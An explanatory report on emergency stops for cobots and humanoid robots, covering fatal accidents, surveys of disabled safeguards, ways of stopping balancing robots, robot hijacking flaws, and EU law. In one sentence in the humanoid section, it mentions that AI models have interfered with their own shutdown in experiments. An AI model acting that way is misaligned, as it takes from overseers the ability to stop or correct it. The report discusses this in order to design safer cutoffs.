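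Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator crouched under the raised forks and pulled out a strip of plastic without first triggering the emergency stop. The forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle. A colleague heard noises over the radio and saw him slumped over the machine. When the machine began to move again, the colleague triggered the emergency stop, but the coordinator already had severe injuries to his chest and jaw.

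The victim was working right beside the vehicle, so he could presumably have used its emergency stop before he crouched down, which would very probably have saved his life. Once the forks were moving, he had almost no time to use it. Washington State FACE reasonably recommended better training and spot checks, but the manual had made using the emergency stop a step in a routine chore, and people skip steps in chores they do often. If the vehicle had waited for a manual reset after every obstacle, the worker would not have had to remember anything, though the company would have lost time.

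The third accident, described in CDC's *Maintenance Mechanic Crushed in Machinery*, involved an automated machine in Nebraska that stamped and cut angle iron. Though not a robot, it also ran without anyone at the controls. A mechanic lay on the floor tightening bolts, with his back to a moving carriage. His helper was on the control platform, putting a cover back on, and could not see him. The helper heard a yell and immediately hit the emergency shutoff on the control panel, but the mechanic died. The helper reacted about as fast as anyone could hope for, but the carriage had probably already caught the mechanic by the time the helper heard the yell.

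Better placement would help in some of these cases. According to Washington State FACE's *New York Case Report 00WA012*, investigators recommended an emergency-stop cable along the whole conveyor after another death in Washington State, on a bottling line where nobody saw the accident. A worker can pull such a cable from any position, perhaps even with one arm trapped. A mobile robot carries its buttons with it, and their position matters just as much. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

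### Stopped robots that start again

The forklift had stopped before it killed the dock coordinator, and other workers have also been killed by machines that had stopped. At the car-parts maker Ajin USA in 2016, an assembly line stopped and four workers entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The trade magazine ISHN reports that the robot restarted abruptly and crushed one of them. OSHA cited the company and two staffing agencies, and the three faced about $2.6 million in total penalties.

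SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a similar death in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance to a robot enclosure stopped the robot when an 18-year-old went in to clean another sensor. A coworker who did not know anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel.

Sometimes people stop only part of a machine. Nebraska FACE's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* describes a 23-year-old at a meat packing plant who stepped onto a conveyor to watch a repair. The conveyor was off, but a light sensor and a computer-controlled platform overhead still had power. His foot tripped the sensor, and the platform came down on his head.

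Pressing an emergency stop beforehand might have prevented some of these restarts, but only while the button stayed pressed. A coworker who believes the enclosure is empty can release the button as easily as press reset. The established remedy is lockout, in which each worker locks the main switch off with a personal padlock and keeps the key. Layne considers guarded areas, combined with complete shutdown and lockout, the most effective way to prevent accidents with conventional robots. At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, so consistent lockout would probably have saved more of those workers than additional stop buttons.

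Lockout is less practical for cobots in normal use, because workers cannot fit a padlock every time they hand a part to the arm.

### A dancing robot in a restaurant

Members of the public have no lockout training and may never have seen a teach pendant. In March 2026, a video of a humanoid robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, spread online. ABC7 News reported in *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) that the robot danced wildly and knocked things off a table while employees tried to restrain it. Employees blamed human error. Ngo reported in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (2026) that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance.

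According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the company told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that staff had moved it closer to a table at a guest's request. This is compatible with the employees' account. The robot did what it had been told to do, but in too small a space. A system that checks only for internal faults would have detected no problem, even though anyone in the restaurant could see that the robot needed to stop.

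TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue* notes that several employees wrestled with the robot while another appeared to be using a phone, as if to stop it through an app. It is not known whether the robot had an emergency-stop button. If it did, the staff either did not know about it or could not reach it past the moving arms. The dance lasted long enough for several people to grab the robot, so someone would have had time to press a button they could find and reach safely. Cutting power to a standing humanoid is also dangerous because the robot may fall.

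In other incidents, there is no time to press a stop button. Three months later, Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reported on a robot that engineers said was working "as intended". Keeping spectators out of range would have prevented the kick. A stop button could only have prevented a second one, because a kick takes a fraction of a second.

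### Safeguards that workers and employers bypass

Safeguards that act by themselves don't depend on anyone reaching a button, but workers often switch them off. In 2006, German accident insurers tried to find out how often. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports the results of 940 questionnaires, mainly from safety inspectors and engineers who knew metalworking companies. On average, respondents estimated that 14 percent of protective devices were permanently disabled and another 23 percent temporarily. Nobody counted the devices, and there were no better figures because German accident statistics had no code for tampering (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*).

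The researchers also examined 202 cases in factories. Workers often bypassed a safeguard because they could not see what the machine was doing with the guard closed. Some machines could not be set up or repaired with every safeguard active. Bypassing also made the work faster, and in many cases managers tolerated it. The operators rated the additional danger much lower than the inspectors did. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, notes that bypassing was also widespread on newer machines, so old equipment was not the main cause.

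DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Its 839 respondents estimated that safeguards were disabled on 27 percent of machines, 17 percent temporarily and 10 percent permanently. The 27 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 37 percent from 2006, because the first survey asked about protective devices rather than machines and covered fewer industries. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the figure was almost 40 percent. Most respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, which is some evidence of progress, though many of them were safety professionals judging their own field.

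The reasons had hardly changed. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63 percent), followed by set-up (52 percent) and repair (51 percent). In the American cases, robots killed people during much the same tasks. DGUV adds that a worker may bypass a safeguard for a rare task and then never restore it. Colleagues who do not know about the change are most at risk.

Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had known that a safeguard was disabled, and one in five had seen a manufacturer's staff disable one, usually while installing or testing a machine. In companies that tolerated bypassing, safeguards were disabled on 33 percent of machines, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. DGUV attributes this difference to the influence of managers. That is plausible, but badly designed machines may also explain part of it, because managers in companies with many such machines have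 more occasions to tolerate bypassing.

A quarter of the respondents reported at least one accident caused by a disabled safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates that there are about 10,000 injuries a year nationwide.

Neither survey was about cobots, and the second did not cover emergency-stop buttons. Workers have less reason to disable a button, because it does not slow anyone down until somebody presses it. They also seem to disable sensors less often than gates. Only 15 percent of respondents said people frequently or permanently disabled devices such as light barriers and pressure mats, compared with 45 percent for movable guards. That is mildly encouraging for cobots, which often rely on scanners.

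On a cobot, however, bypassing a safeguard may require no tools. An employee who knows the safety password can raise the speed limit to meet a production target, or shrink the zone in which a scanner slows the arm. The next person at the bench faces the same danger as if an intruder had changed the settings, but a firewall would not prevent the change. Comparing the checksum of the current settings with the approved one could reveal it.

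### The case for the button

If a gate switch or scanner is disabled, the emergency stop may be the only safeguard left. A button, its contacts and some cable also cost little compared with a robot arm. These are good reasons to have an emergency stop even on a machine that should never need it.

A person can also press a stop button without understanding what has gone wrong. The colleague at the bottling plant did not need to know why the forklift was moving, and could not have known. In the 1984 accident, the rescuers had to work out how to drive the robot off the victim with a pendant, a device made for programming it, and they failed with the first one. At the Cupertino restaurant, finding the right control in an app while plates were flying would have been a similar task. Bystanders can also press the button, which matters when the robot has trapped the victim's arms.

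A stop button helps most when an injury gets worse over time, as when an arm presses on someone's chest, a gripper has closed on a sleeve or a vehicle keeps pushing a person against a wall. In these cases, a stop that removes the force and lets someone push the machine away helps a great deal, even several seconds after contact.

The accident records probably understate how useful the button is. If somebody presses it in time, nobody is hurt, so the event does not appear among Layne's deaths, the OSHA reports or the Ohio claims. Those records cover cases in which the button failed to prevent the injury, was out of reach or was never pressed. The German survey gives some evidence of the missing events, since 27 percent of respondents knew of at least one near accident after somebody had disabled a safeguard, but it did not cover what had prevented the harm.

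Manufacturers could fill part of this gap. A cobot's safety controller already registers every press of the emergency stop, and the robot could also store the time, the arm's speed and the force on its joints. Many presses would be tests or habits, such as stopping the robot before a break. But a press while the arm was meeting unexpected resistance might mean it had hit someone, and a few thousand robots might record enough of these presses within a year to show how often the button limits an injury.

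## Humanoid and legged robots: stopping a machine that must balance

When a fixed cobot arm loses power, springs close its brakes and it stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so without power it collapses, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Several manufacturers have therefore replaced the plain power cut with a gentler stop, in which the robot halts, sits down or sinks slowly to the floor. Unlike a hard-wired stop, most of these stops need working software, sensors and a charged battery during the emergency.

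### What happens when the power goes

A standing robot stays up while its centre of mass, the point where its weight balances, is above the area under and between its feet. That area is small on a two-legged robot, so a nudge or a swinging arm can move the centre of mass past its edge. The robot's computer measures the body's tilt many times a second and corrects it by turning the ankles and hips or by taking a step. Cutting the power stops these corrections, and the knees lose their stiffness.

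*Emergency Halt Procedure*, part of the manual for the two-legged research robot Kangaroo, describes how the legs go limp and the robot collapses under its own weight when someone presses the emergency stop. The manual tells users to secure the robot to a crane or other support before they press the button, and to keep clear. These precautions are practical during a planned experiment, but in a real emergency there is no time to secure the robot. They also conflict with the idea behind ISO 13850 that people should be able to press the button without thinking about the consequences.

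The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, is 1.27 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, according to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor. If it toppled like a stiff pole with its weight spread evenly along its length, its head would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second. The fall would release about 218 joules, more than the 191 joules of a fully loaded MiR100 driving at 1.5 metres per second. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take about 1.1 seconds, so a bystander who needs a second to react would barely have time to move.

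A robot whose knees went limp would fold up and land closer to its feet, so the pole calculation describes a worse fall than is typical. But some humanoids are much heavier than the G1. By the same calculation, a robot weighing 68 kilograms and standing 1.7 metres tall would release about 570 joules as it fell.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by Nathan Bivans, argues that cutting the power to a walking humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Bivans has a commercial interest in the subject as chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems for robots, but the physics supports him. Cutting the power can still be the right choice. If a humanoid is pressing someone against a wall or hitting them repeatedly, a fall may do less harm than letting it continue. The best response depends on what the robot is doing, but a simple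 button triggers the same response every time.

A walking robot also can't stop by simply holding still. In a common simplified model, the robot is a single weight on top of a weightless leg. To come to rest, it must put its foot down ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of v√(h/g), where v is its speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At the G1's top speed of 2 metres per second, with the centre of mass 0.7 metres up, that distance is about 53 centimetres. At 0.5 metres per second it is about 13 centimetres. Stopping a fast walk therefore takes at least one well-aimed step onto clear floor, which the robot can't take if it loses power in mid-stride.

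### Sitting, sinking, locking and braking

The gentlest option is for the robot to sit or kneel under its own control, which lowers its centre of mass and so reduces the energy of any later fall. The G1 folds to a height of 69 centimetres, and toppling from there would release a little over half the energy of a fall from standing. However, the robot has to sense its posture, keep its balance on the way down and have enough charge to drive its legs. It also needs room to sit, and an injured person may be lying there.

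Another option is damping, in which each joint resists movement more strongly the faster it turns but does not hold a position. The robot sinks more slowly than it would drop, but it can still land on someone.

Robots usually produce this resistance through their motor drives and software. But the type of electric motor common in robot joints also resists turning when a circuit connects its windings to each other, even without a power supply. A fixed circuit could therefore damp the joints without software when somebody presses the button. Among the gentler stops for a two-legged robot, this would come closest to a hard-wired one, although the resistance might be too weak for a heavy robot. The manuals for current robots do not explain which method they use.

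Locking the joints, as a fixed arm does, also works without power if springs close the brakes. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes ThreeHalves, a four-legged rescue machine under development in California. Its maker says it has fail-safe brakes and pin locks, but some people online suspect the project is an art stunt, so it is weak evidence that the design works. Locking suits a four-legged robot with all its feet on the ground, but a two-legged robot locked in mid-stride would topple much like the stiff pole in the calculation above. Locked arms could also keep hold of someone, and brakes add weight to every joint.

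A category 1 stop helps only if the robot stops in a posture it can hold without power. Otherwise, the stop only delays the fall by a few seconds.

| Way of stopping | What must still work | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | The circuit that cuts it | The robot collapses |
| Lock the joints | Brakes or pins | It topples if caught off balance |
| Damp the joints | Motor drives or a fixed circuit | It sinks and may land on someone |
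| Sit or kneel | Balance software, sensors, battery | It needs time and free floor |
| Halt, then cut power | Balance software, sensors, battery | It may fall when the power goes |

With the last two stopping methods, the designer has to decide when to cut the power if the software fails. A short timer is enough on a fixed arm, but it would make a humanoid fall. If the safety controller allows three seconds for sitting down, an intruder who controls the walking software could instead walk the robot another 6 metres at 2 metres per second before it collapsed. Without a time limit, a working robot that sits down slowly would never fall unnecessarily, but the intruder could ignore the stop until the battery ran out.

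A time limit followed by a damped fall seems the best compromise. The software has until the limit to bring the robot down gently, and then a separate circuit cuts the robot's drive power even if the software has done nothing. In experiments, AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, which is another reason to keep the power cutoff outside any software that such a model could change.

Bivans proposes more levels of response, so that a robot can slow down or change course instead of making an emergency stop, which could prevent many unnecessary falls. But he also wants robots to exchange safety signals with a site-wide controller and with each other, and writes that safety "must be a networked utility". This would give an intruder on the network more ways to influence how a robot responds to danger. The robot also still needs a way to stop by itself if the network fails.

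### What manufacturers have built

Agility Robotics, an American company whose two-legged robot Digit moves containers in warehouses and factories, has changed Digit's emergency stop several times. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication between the two failed, the robot stopped, which is the usual safe response, but stopping made it fall and created a new hazard.

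Agility then put a safety PLC inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also triggers when communication fails. The motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The safety PLC's functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That rating does not measure how reliably Digit keeps its balance while stopping. Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby and kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

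In September 2026, Agility unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot watches for people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down, depending on what it detects. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that robot and worker share a space but keep a safe distance. This is a lower standard than the one for a cobot arm, which may touch a person within its force limits. But until recently no humanoid met even this standard, according to Melonie Wise, an Agility executive quoted by Tech Briefs before the launch.

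If a robot sits down when someone approaches, cutting its power in an emergency is much less dangerous because it is already on the floor, an advantage that a better stop button can't provide. But the robot must first notice the person, and the Digit 5 does this with AI software on an Nvidia computer. Agility Robotics writes that manufacturers should measure how such software fails and continue to monitor it in use. Buyers should ask for those measurements, because a promotional video of a robot kneeling shows only that the system can work. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, reports that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels.

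Other manufacturers have made different choices. Kangaroo has a red button on its body and another on a wireless remote, both of which cut the motor power. The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has a button on its rear that switches all joints to damping. The company warns that the robot may then settle to the ground, and says a button on the control program's screen has the same effect. The on-screen button is convenient for an operator at a desk, but someone beside the robot without the program open can use only the physical one.

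The emergency stop on the G1 is a key combination on the handheld controller. MYBOTSHOP instructs owners to press it if the robot enters an unexpected state, and the robot then goes into damping and slowly falls. These instructions don't mention a stop button on the body. The battery has a power switch, but turning the robot off requires holding it for more than two seconds, which would be difficult and dangerous while the robot is moving. MagicLab's *Remote control button description* likewise places its humanoid's emergency stop on a lever of the remote controller.

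The X2, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, also stops through its controller. For an ordinary shutdown, AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* tells the user to seat the robot on a stool and support it from behind, and recommends damping the joints before letting them go limp. In an emergency, the user skips these steps and makes the joints limp at once. Probably nobody is holding the robot at that moment, so it is more likely to fall than in an ordinary shutdown.

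| Robot | Where a person triggers the stop | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Button on the body or wireless remote | Loses power and collapses |
| RBQ, four-legged | Button on the rear or on a screen | Damps its joints and may sink |
| Digit, fourth generation | Emergency-stop button | Halts, then loses power |
| Unitree G1 | Handheld controller | Damps its joints and slowly falls |
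| AgiBot X2 | Handheld controller | Goes limp |

Some robots fall more gently when they lose balance on their own than when somebody presses the emergency button. The robot football team B-Human uses Booster humanoids, whose joints partly damp a fall to protect the motors when the torso tilts too far. B-Human describes the robot as "unstiff" after somebody presses the emergency button. Damping the fall after a button press could also protect bystanders.

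A humanoid that works around the public needs both a handheld stop and a stop button on its body. The handheld stop lets an operator act without going near a moving robot, but the person in danger is often someone else. A visitor whom a G1 has knocked over can't reach a controller in the operator's hand, and may not know who the operator is. Anyone nearby can use a button on the body, but they may have to reach past swinging arms to press it, as the restaurant staff in Cupertino might have had to do.

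The radio link is another weak point. Unitree supplied a separate emergency-brake remote for the Go1, an earlier four-legged robot, and told owners in the *Go1 User Manual* (2021) to use it within 10 metres, away from obstacles and electromagnetic interference. For the G1, the retailer RoboSavvy sells an additional wireless stop that sends a heartbeat signal four times a second. If the robot loses this signal for more than two seconds, it goes into damping. At full speed, a G1 could walk 4 metres in that time. A shorter delay would cause more false stops, and a humanoid that falls because of one may damage itself or hit someone.

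### ISO 25785-1 and the Chinese plans

Existing safety standards do not cover this problem well. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces. Agility proposed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, and is helping to write it. Agility has more experience than most companies with humanoids in factories, but it would also benefit from rules that fit Digit's design, so it matters that competitors and safety specialists take part.

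ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By mid-2026, ISO members were reviewing it as a committee draft. It still needed a wider vote and final approval, so publication before the second half of 2027 would be quick. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", so cutting the power may create a hazard. ISO has published the scope but not the requirements, so it isn't yet clear whether the standard will require a robot to sit, allow a damped fall or leave the choice to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A second part will cover how integrators install these robots.

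Many robots that the public meets would fall outside the standard. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which rules out restaurants, shops, trade shows and homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A remote-controlled humanoid dancing at a public event would be excluded for both reasons, even though children may be standing next to it. ISO refers to other standards for non-industrial robots, such as ISO 13482.

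China may go further by making its rules compulsory. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on planned mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes only the planned ethics standard in detail. That standard would require a one-press switch to turn off a robot's "emotional mode". The switch would limit how the robot talks to people but would not stop its motors. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and concerns whether to start the standards projects, so it is too early to know whether China will require an emergency-stop button or specify how a humanoid must come to rest.

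### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid manufacturer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. His complaint includes allegations about Figure's emergency stop. He also alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

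According to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, Gruendel says he recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency-stop system. Gruendel alleges that the company instead dropped the emergency stop's certification, according to Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. He also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls, and that test data showed the robots producing forces far above those needed to fracture an adult's skull.

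Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. No ruling on the allegations appears to have been published.

Even if Gruendel is right about the certification, the robots may have had a stop button. Certification would mean that an outside body had checked whether the stop worked as intended. That check matters more on a humanoid than on a fixed arm because stopping a humanoid can cause harm in more ways. A law that required only a button would not settle this dispute. It is also harder to know what a certificate would have covered because there is no published standard for balancing robots. An assessor could test the button and its circuits against existing standards without establishing that the robot would come to rest safely.

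### Unitree's flaws in 2025 and 2026

Security researchers have taken over Unitree's robots by radio two years in a row. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. The flaw affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* classifies it as a command injection, the same type of flaw that Universal Robots patched in 2026.

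An attacker within Bluetooth range could use the flaw to gain full control of the robot's computer. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes the researchers' warning that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots in range and take them over without human help. Particle News reports that Unitree acknowledged the problem on 29 September and said most of the fixes were complete.

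In August 2026, after about three months of work, Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over a G1. One used a service on the robot's local network that did not check uploaded files properly. The other started over Bluetooth and relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which gave any customer a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. With that key and a buffer overflow in the robot's Bluetooth software, an attacker could gain full control. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the Bluetooth route reached the computer that controls the robot's walking.

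This attack could also spread from one robot to another. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme tried it on two robots in the same room. That test shows that the method works, but not how far the attack would spread in a warehouse, where robots may be out of range of each other or run different software versions.

Unitree fixed the flaw in its cloud service in the summer of 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported it, and paid him $5,000 in total. He described working with the company as close to ideal. The fix stopped strangers from obtaining the key to someone else's robot, but owners could still obtain the key to their own, and the Bluetooth flaws on the robot itself remained when he published. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. At the end of August, The Hacker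 News could not confirm that any firmware release closed either route, so owners did not know which version to install.

Neither disclosure appears to have included a test of the emergency stop. Laflamme says an intruder could disable collision detection and "other safety checks", but Paganini reports no experiment in which Laflamme disabled them. The omission is consistent with Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, which found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. The emergency stop involves both subjects, so researchers in either could easily leave it to the other.

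The G1's design gives reason to doubt that its stop would work during such an attack. The operator's key press reaches the robot by radio, and a component inside the robot then has to put the joints into damping. If that component is the computer that controls walking, an intruder who controls the computer could make the robot ignore the request. RoboSavvy's additional wireless stop also puts the robot into damping, so it might fail for the same reason. If the stop signal reaches the motor drives without passing through that computer, the stop would probably still work. Unitree could settle the question by publishing a diagram of the signal's path, and a laboratory could test the stop on a robot hanging from a frame.

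In July 2026 the US government announced trade restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots, citing concerns about national security, cybersecurity and supply chains, according to ChinaTechNews. The restrictions do not fix flaws in robots already in laboratories and workplaces, and American or European humanoids could have similar flaws.

An intruder might also cause harm by triggering a humanoid's emergency stop, as with the forced stop on the Raven II surgical robot. A humanoid could fall if it is stopped while walking beside someone, carrying a heavy box or standing at the top of a staircase. Manufacturers therefore have to make it come down gently even when the stop command is false.

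## European law and the 2025 robot standard: a stop button plus protection against tampering

From 20 January 2027, a company that puts a new robot on the European market must protect the robot's safety functions against tampering and make the robot record changes to its software and settings, in addition to fitting an emergency stop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets these requirements. It replaces a 2006 directive that already required an emergency stop but did not mention deliberate attacks. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, also added cybersecurity requirements. American employers face looser demands because OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, has no rule specific to robots.

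### The emergency-stop duty and its exemptions

Under the Machinery Regulation, people must be able to identify, see and reach the emergency-stop device quickly. The device must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks" and work in every operating mode. The regulation's rules on latching, restarting and using the stop only as a backup to other safeguards are much the same as those in ISO 13850.

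The regulation exempts hand-held and hand-guided portable machines, such as drills. It also exempts any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the risk. A large fan without a brake might qualify, since it coasts for just as long whichever switch cuts its power.

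A cobot manufacturer is unlikely to qualify for either exemption. An arm bolted to a bench isn't portable, even if a worker sometimes leads it by hand, and a stop that takes the force out of an arm pressing on someone lessens the risk. A two-legged robot that can stop gently would also need an emergency stop. Its maker might argue that cutting the power makes it fall, but the regulation doesn't require an immediate power cut, and it allows the emergency stop to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, which could include sitting down.

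When several machines work together, their stop controls must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. On Universal Robots' older arms, an emergency stop shared with another machine depended on the safety configuration, so an intruder who deleted that configuration would have removed the shared stop that the new law requires.

The regulation does not require a remote stop. Manufacturers who offer wireless control must ensure that losing the connection does not create a hazard, so a wireless stop button that fails without warning while the robot keeps moving would not comply. If a machine meets the regulation, member states may not block its sale on grounds the regulation already covers. A single country therefore probably could not require a remote kill switch (a shutdown command sent over a network) on every robot sold there.

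### Protection against corruption

"Corruption" in the regulation means an unwanted change to software, data or hardware, accidental or deliberate. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately against both kinds of change. It must also protect hardware that gives access to this software. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running.

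A separate section requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". It also prohibits changes to settings by operators or the machine itself if those changes could create a hazard.

The machine must collect evidence whenever someone intervenes in its software or changes its configuration. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that this includes authorised interventions. The record would therefore cover both an intruder and an employee who knows the password and raises the speed limit to meet a production target. For safety software uploaded after the sale, the log must remain available for five years after each upload.

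Such a log would help investigators after an accident. On a MiR100 with an altered safety program, for example, it could show that the scanners had not simply failed. But the regulation does not require anyone to read the log regularly, and the five-year log exists only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when an authority asks. If an intruder raised an arm's speed limit at nine o'clock, a worker who started at ten would get no warning. The regulation also does not specify where the machine must store the log. An intruder who controls the main computer might erase a log kept there, so it would be better to store it on the safety controller or a separate device.

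The regulation does not define "adequate" protection. A simple checksum, like the one on Universal Robots' arms, catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes by a skilled attacker, so it meets only half of the duty. After the attack on the MiR100, a default password that gives access to every robot of a model would be hard to defend as adequate. A digital signature or a physical lock on reprogramming would be much more likely to qualify.

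The regulation also ranks protective measures. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. Advice to keep a robot on a separate network belongs to the last step. In 2018, Universal Robots answered two published flaws mainly with such advice. A manufacturer could no longer rely on it alone for a robot sold after January 2027 if a better design was possible.

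### A perfect button on an open controller

A hypothetical cobot has a flawless emergency-stop button on its teach pendant. The button is large and red, with two channels and a latch. Its signal goes to a safety controller that has the correct program at delivery, but anyone on the factory network can replace that program without a password, and the controller keeps no record of the change.

| Duty in the Machinery Regulation | Does the cobot comply? | Reason |
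|---|---|---|
| Visible, quickly accessible emergency stop that latches | Yes | The button does all of this |
| Emergency stop works in every operating mode | Yes, at delivery | The original program stops the arm in all modes |
| Remote connections create no hazard | No | A stranger can remove the speed limits |
| Adequate protection of safety software | No | The controller has none |
| Control system withstands foreseeable attacks | No | Researchers have published attacks of this type |
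| Evidence of interventions | No | The controller keeps no record |

Rewiring the button to cut motor power directly would improve this cobot but not make it legal. An intruder could no longer disable the button, but could still raise the speed limits and make the controller ignore the scanner that should stop the arm when someone approaches. Adding a log would satisfy only the duty to collect evidence. A cobot with a perfectly locked controller but no emergency stop would still breach the emergency-stop duty.

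The manufacturer would have a weak defence if it argued that an attack is not "reasonably foreseeable" because nobody has reported one on such a robot in a real factory. Researchers have published ways to change robots' safety settings since 2017, and intruders tampered with a refinery's safety controllers that same year. But the regulation contains no test of foreseeability, so authorities and courts will have to decide which attacks count.

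A market inspector could check the button by pressing it, but checking the controller takes someone who can connect to it and try to load a program. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses conformity itself and then applies the CE mark to declare that the machine complies. The regulation requires special assessment procedures for safety logic units sold as separate products, but a controller built into an arm is not sold separately. The imaginary cobot could therefore reach customers with a CE mark before any outsider had tested its controller. Authorities can order a withdrawal or recall once they discover the flaw.

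### The start date and the AI Act's "stop" button

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Older documents give 14 January, but the EU later corrected the date, as a table by IBF Solutions shows. The later date appears in a 2026 document from the Northern Ireland Assembly (the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland) and in *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, by the Swedish research institute RISE.

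The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but left this date and the duties against tampering unchanged. The amendment changes how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machines that use AI for safety.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer halt the system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This stop is for the overseer, who may be in another room, while an emergency stop is also for the worker beside the machine. It halts the AI system, and the developer may implement it entirely in software, so a button on a screen could satisfy Article 14 without meeting the requirements for an emergency stop. The "safe state" requirement matters for a humanoid because halting the program that keeps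 it balanced would make it fall.

Since the amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight and cybersecurity. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes, so it is too early to know whether robots will need a second stop control for their AI. For now, a robot with AI needs the same ordinary emergency stop as any other machine.

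Many cobots will never need to meet these additional rules, which apply to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as a self-learning vision system that detects people and stops the arm. According to the amendment's preamble, software that only makes the robot work faster does not perform a safety function. However, the amended definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people, which could include AI software that keeps a humanoid robot upright.

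### Updates and reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation mostly concerns the machine as the manufacturer first sells it. The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties that continue after the sale. The Act covers hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use involves a data connection to a device or network, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Nearly every modern cobot fits that description.

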